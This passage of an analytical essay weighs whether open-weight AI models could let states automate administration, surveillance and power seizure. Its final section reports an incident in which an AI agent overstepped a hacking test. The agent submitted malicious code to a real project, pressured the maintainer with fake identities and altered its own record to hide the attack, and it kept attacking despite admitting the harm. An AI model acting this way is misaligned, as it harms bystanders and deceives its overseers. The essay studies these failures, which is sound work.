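The leading laboratories may have had equally good models before releasing them, so the true gaps could be longer. Even so, half a year is short compared with the time a government needs to change how an office works. The United Arab Emirates allowed two years for its plan to move half of government to AI agents.

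Companies could stop publishing their models, and Mozilla reports that Washington considered a ban in 2026 before deciding against one. But if the first premise holds, a copy a state already has will remain good enough for the same task.

Some uses may have been possible for a while. Weber predicted in *Why DeepSeek Is So Dangerous* (March 2025) that cheap open models would help China automate its surveillance and export the technology. He imagined AI agents cancelling the holiday bookings of people the state has confined to one area, or phoning activists after a protest to warn them. Cancelling a booking takes little more than access to the booking system.

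### Do coding scores tell us anything about casework?

Amazon released Ergo on 1 December 2026. Amazon (2026) compared Ergo with other models on software tasks from Amazon's own business, which the company had kept out of Ergo's training. It also published results for very long tasks and for three tests of professional work. The table includes two of these tests, AutomationBench-AA and GDPval-AA, a version of the GDPval test described earlier. On the third, Briefcase-AA, which rates models on a different scale, Ergo scored 1,615 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1,797.

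| Test | Ergo (open) | Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | Claude Fable 5.2 (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's software tasks | 65.4 | 58.6 | 85.3 | 78.7 |
| Amazon's very long tasks | 20.5 | 13.1 | 60.1 | 72.6 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 70.0 | 73.3 | 69.5 | 76.4 |
| GDPval-AA | 86.2 | 89.0 | 90.8 | 84.4 |

Ergo is 20 points behind Claude Opus 5.5 on software but level with it on AutomationBench-AA. Similarly, GPT-5.5 leads the open-weight Mistral Large 4 by 55.3 to 39.4 on Amazon's software tasks but trails it by 47.3 to 57.8 on AutomationBench-AA. The size of the gap between two models in coding is therefore weak evidence of the size of their gap in office work.

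Coding and administrative work both consist of many small steps with software tools, so coding scores are some guide to how well an agent would do administrative work. But when a program doesn't run, the agent gets an error message it can use to correct itself, and it gets no such message when it refuses a benefit to someone who qualifies.

The near-tie on GDPval-AA is less informative than the one on AutomationBench-AA because GDPval-AA barely separates strong models from weak ones. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 78.7 on GDPval-AA but only 3.0 on AutomationBench-AA.

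None of these scores measures whether a model gets the same case right every time. The office-jobs test by Li and colleagues measures this, and Kimi-K3 fell much further behind Claude Opus 5 when models had to succeed on every run. Open-weight models may therefore be further behind the frontier in reliability than Amazon's results suggest.

### Can a state buy consistency?

Designing a system for a narrow task can close much of that gap. This happened in the test by Han and colleagues when Kimi K3 wrote a tax program instead of calculating each return itself.

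An office can also run a model three times on each case and take the majority answer. If each run is right with probability *p* and the runs are independent, the majority is right with probability *p*²(3 − 2*p*). This raises accuracy from 90% to 97.2%, but on a kind of case that the model gets right only 40% of the time, it lowers accuracy to 35.2%. Repetition therefore reduces errors from occasional slips but increases them where the model usually misunderstands the case. It also works only if the model drafts decisions without carrying them out, since the office has to compare the answers before it cancels anyone's benefit.

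A state can afford to run a cheap model several times on the same task. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, UK AISI found that Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents. For the price of one attempt with Opus, a state could make 44 with DeepSeek. Prices for office work will differ, but with a gap that large, a state could try a task two or three times with the cheaper model and still spend less.

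Review is the least dependable of the three. Weber expects that officers would still have to confirm an AI agent's proposals, but that most would click "confirm" without much thought because the system had always worked before. In the test described earlier, police supervisors approved AI-assisted reports as often as ordinary ones, although they found the AI-assisted reports less complete.

A state can also get consistent decisions by making the rule cruder. Suppose the law delays benefits for anyone who quits a job without good cause. Deciding what counts as good cause takes judgement, but if the law imposed the same four-week delay on everyone who quits, a simple program could apply it perfectly. A cleaner who left because her supervisor harassed her would then have to wait four weeks too, despite having good cause.

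### When the public has AI too

How capable the state's AI must be also depends on the AI its own population can use against it. Citizens and criminals can use AI to forge documents, appeal against decisions, evade tax and break into government systems, and these uses put very different demands on the state.

Forgery raises the required AI capability most in offices that judge documents by how they look. Human officials offer little protection, because in experiments that Puri cites, people recognised AI-generated faces and voices only about 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A better detector would help until forgers got a better generator. If a state's registers are too poor to check documents against, it may have to ask people to come in person, which takes staff.

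The main difficulty with appeals is their volume. Suppose an office refuses 100,000 claims a year, 5% of the refused claimants appeal, and each appeal takes a referee three hours. The office needs about eight referees. If AI makes appeals so easy to write that half of the refused claimants appeal, it needs about 83. Many of these appeals will be justified, and a government that answers to courts has to hear them. A dictator can abolish the right to appeal, so appeals hardly raise the level of AI capability he needs to replace officials.

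AI can help a café owner evade tax by producing false accounts that are consistent with each other, but it does not help employees hide wages that their employers report. The contest between taxpayers' AI and the tax authority's AI matters most for large businesses with complicated accounts.

Nobody knows whether AI censorship and surveillance tools will help governments more than AI helps the people they watch. In Truex's *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, an interview with two scholars of Chinese censorship, Molly Roberts describes a cat-and-mouse game in which people change their behaviour once they learn how the government is watching. Jennifer Pan points out that the models which help a state sort text also produce far more text to sort. The cost of reading that text is a minor obstacle, because AI providers usually charge more for writing a token than for reading one, but it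 is harder to work out which messages reflect what people really think.

### Breaking into the state's own systems

Intrusion is the biggest problem for the fourth premise. Where software imposes penalties by changing records, anyone who can alter the records can cancel a penalty or impose one on somebody else.

UK AISI tested models on a simulated company network in which a complete attack took 32 steps, about 20 hours' work for a human expert. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. The network had no defenders, so a well-run ministry would be harder to attack. But government offices are often slow to install updates, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a later test in which GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each.

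AISI regards the months before open-weight models catch up as time for defenders to prepare with the best closed models. A state that cannot get those models loses much of that advantage, and it may also face foreign attackers who have them. It can still install updates quickly, keep backups and disconnect its most important registers from the internet. But it does need more capable AI to defend its systems when attackers have better models.

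A state can also try to weaken its opponents' AI. Roberts notes that China blocks ChatGPT and controls the domestic models that most people use. Such controls are less effective against determined opponents, who can run small models on their own computers. Puri estimates that ten older chips, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would be enough for any of the fraud and disinformation campaigns he studied. Ordinary business uses need more computing power, so a state could not cut off criminals without cutting off its companies.

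### What it takes to seize a state

Davidson and colleagues set a far higher threshold, writing in April 2025 that AI would notably raise the risk of a coup only with "capabilities far beyond those we see today". They meant AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy, persuasion, hacking and public administration, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers.

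A high capability threshold makes sense for seizing power, because people who attempt it face opponents who plan, adapt and may have AI of their own. In Filan's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview, Davidson argues that plotters would gain a big strategic advantage if they controlled powerful AI and denied it to their opponents. That advantage depends on having more capable AI than their opponents, which a model six months behind the frontier might not provide.

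The plotters also have to do without people who might refuse. Davidson gives the example of a military regime in Ghana that handed back power because so much of society was dissatisfied with its rule. Sufficiently powerful AI might have replaced the people whose cooperation the regime needed. Less capable AI would leave some of them in place, and in Seoul one colonel at an airspace desk was enough to delay the operation by 40 minutes. To replace everyone who might refuse, AI has to be able to do even the hardest task in the chain of command.

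But Davidson and colleagues ask what it would take to seize a state with almost no human help, which is much harder than running one with fewer staff. A ruler already in office has legal authority, government records and people who are used to obeying. He can automate the easy tasks and keep people for the hard ones. For example, a tax office can replace half its clerks with software that would be useless for planning a coup.

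The two thresholds are connected, however. Davidson says in the interview that control of a tenth of the armed forces could be enough if the rest did nothing. If modest AI has already replaced many of the officials who might have objected, a later plotter has fewer people to win over and may need less capable AI. Claims made in April 2025 about "today" are also out of date. Police robots still can't make an arrest, but UK AISI reports that two models released in April 2026 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since its tests began.

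### Unusual cases and long investigations

Some of the state's ordinary work also needs the best models. Tracing hidden ownership through several countries, or working out who is behind a corruption ring, can take an investigator months. On Amazon's very long tasks, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 72.6 and the best open-weight model 20.5, a far wider gap than on any test of office work in the table. Mozilla concludes that both kinds of model can handle tasks of under eight hours, but it counts a model as able to do a task if it succeeds half the time.

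There are few such cases, so a state can leave them to people or rent a frontier model for them. But renting is awkward for the cases a ruler cares about most. If he suspects his generals of plotting against him, for example, he will not want to send the evidence to a foreign company.

A small staff can handle unusual cases only while they are rare. Suppose an office receives a million claims a year and passes 2% of them to people, who spend an hour on each. That takes 11 staff. If a flood destroys a region's homes and records, and 30% of the claims no longer fit the rules, the office needs 167 staff. It has already dismissed the caseworkers who knew how to handle such claims. A more capable model might cope with many of them, which is a good reason to keep one in reserve.

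Roberts cites Eddie Yang's argument that a censorship model trained in quiet times may also fail in a political crisis, when people suddenly write what they had kept to themselves.

### Capable agents that break the rules

More capable AI agents are not always more obedient. In July 2026, UK AISI tested whether AI agents could break into a simulated network. The agents had access to the live internet, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking, so conditions differed from those of public use. UK AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions that went beyond the test, in 10 of 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

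In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. Faulty instructions made the task look impossible in some runs, but the agent also broke the rules in runs where it had what it needed.

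Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the incident in a simulation. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's summary of its work, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. When they asked Mythos 5 separately, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person, but it still continued the attack in every replay they observed. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

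Five other models also frequently attacked in situations where, by their own account, attacking would harm real people. Claude Opus 5.5 did not, perhaps partly because it more often suspected it was being tested. The problem therefore does not simply grow with capability, and older models are not necessarily safer.

An office may not be able to supervise its agents by questioning them, because an agent's answers may not predict what it does. Reading its reasoning may not help either. Mythos 5 often justified its attacks with bad arguments that the target was simulated, and Järviniemi and colleagues warn that such reasoning can mislead a monitor. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) notes that people increasingly give models long tasks without supervision, as fully replacing an official would involve doing.

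A ruler who wants AI because it will not refuse orders also needs it to obey prohibitions. The risk that it will ignore them is greatest when a capable agent has a difficult goal and broad access to other systems. An agent ordered to clear a backlog of claims, for example, might close them unread because that is quickest. A program that only compares payslips with employers' reports cannot do that, so for routine work a state may have good reason to choose the less capable system even if it can afford the best.
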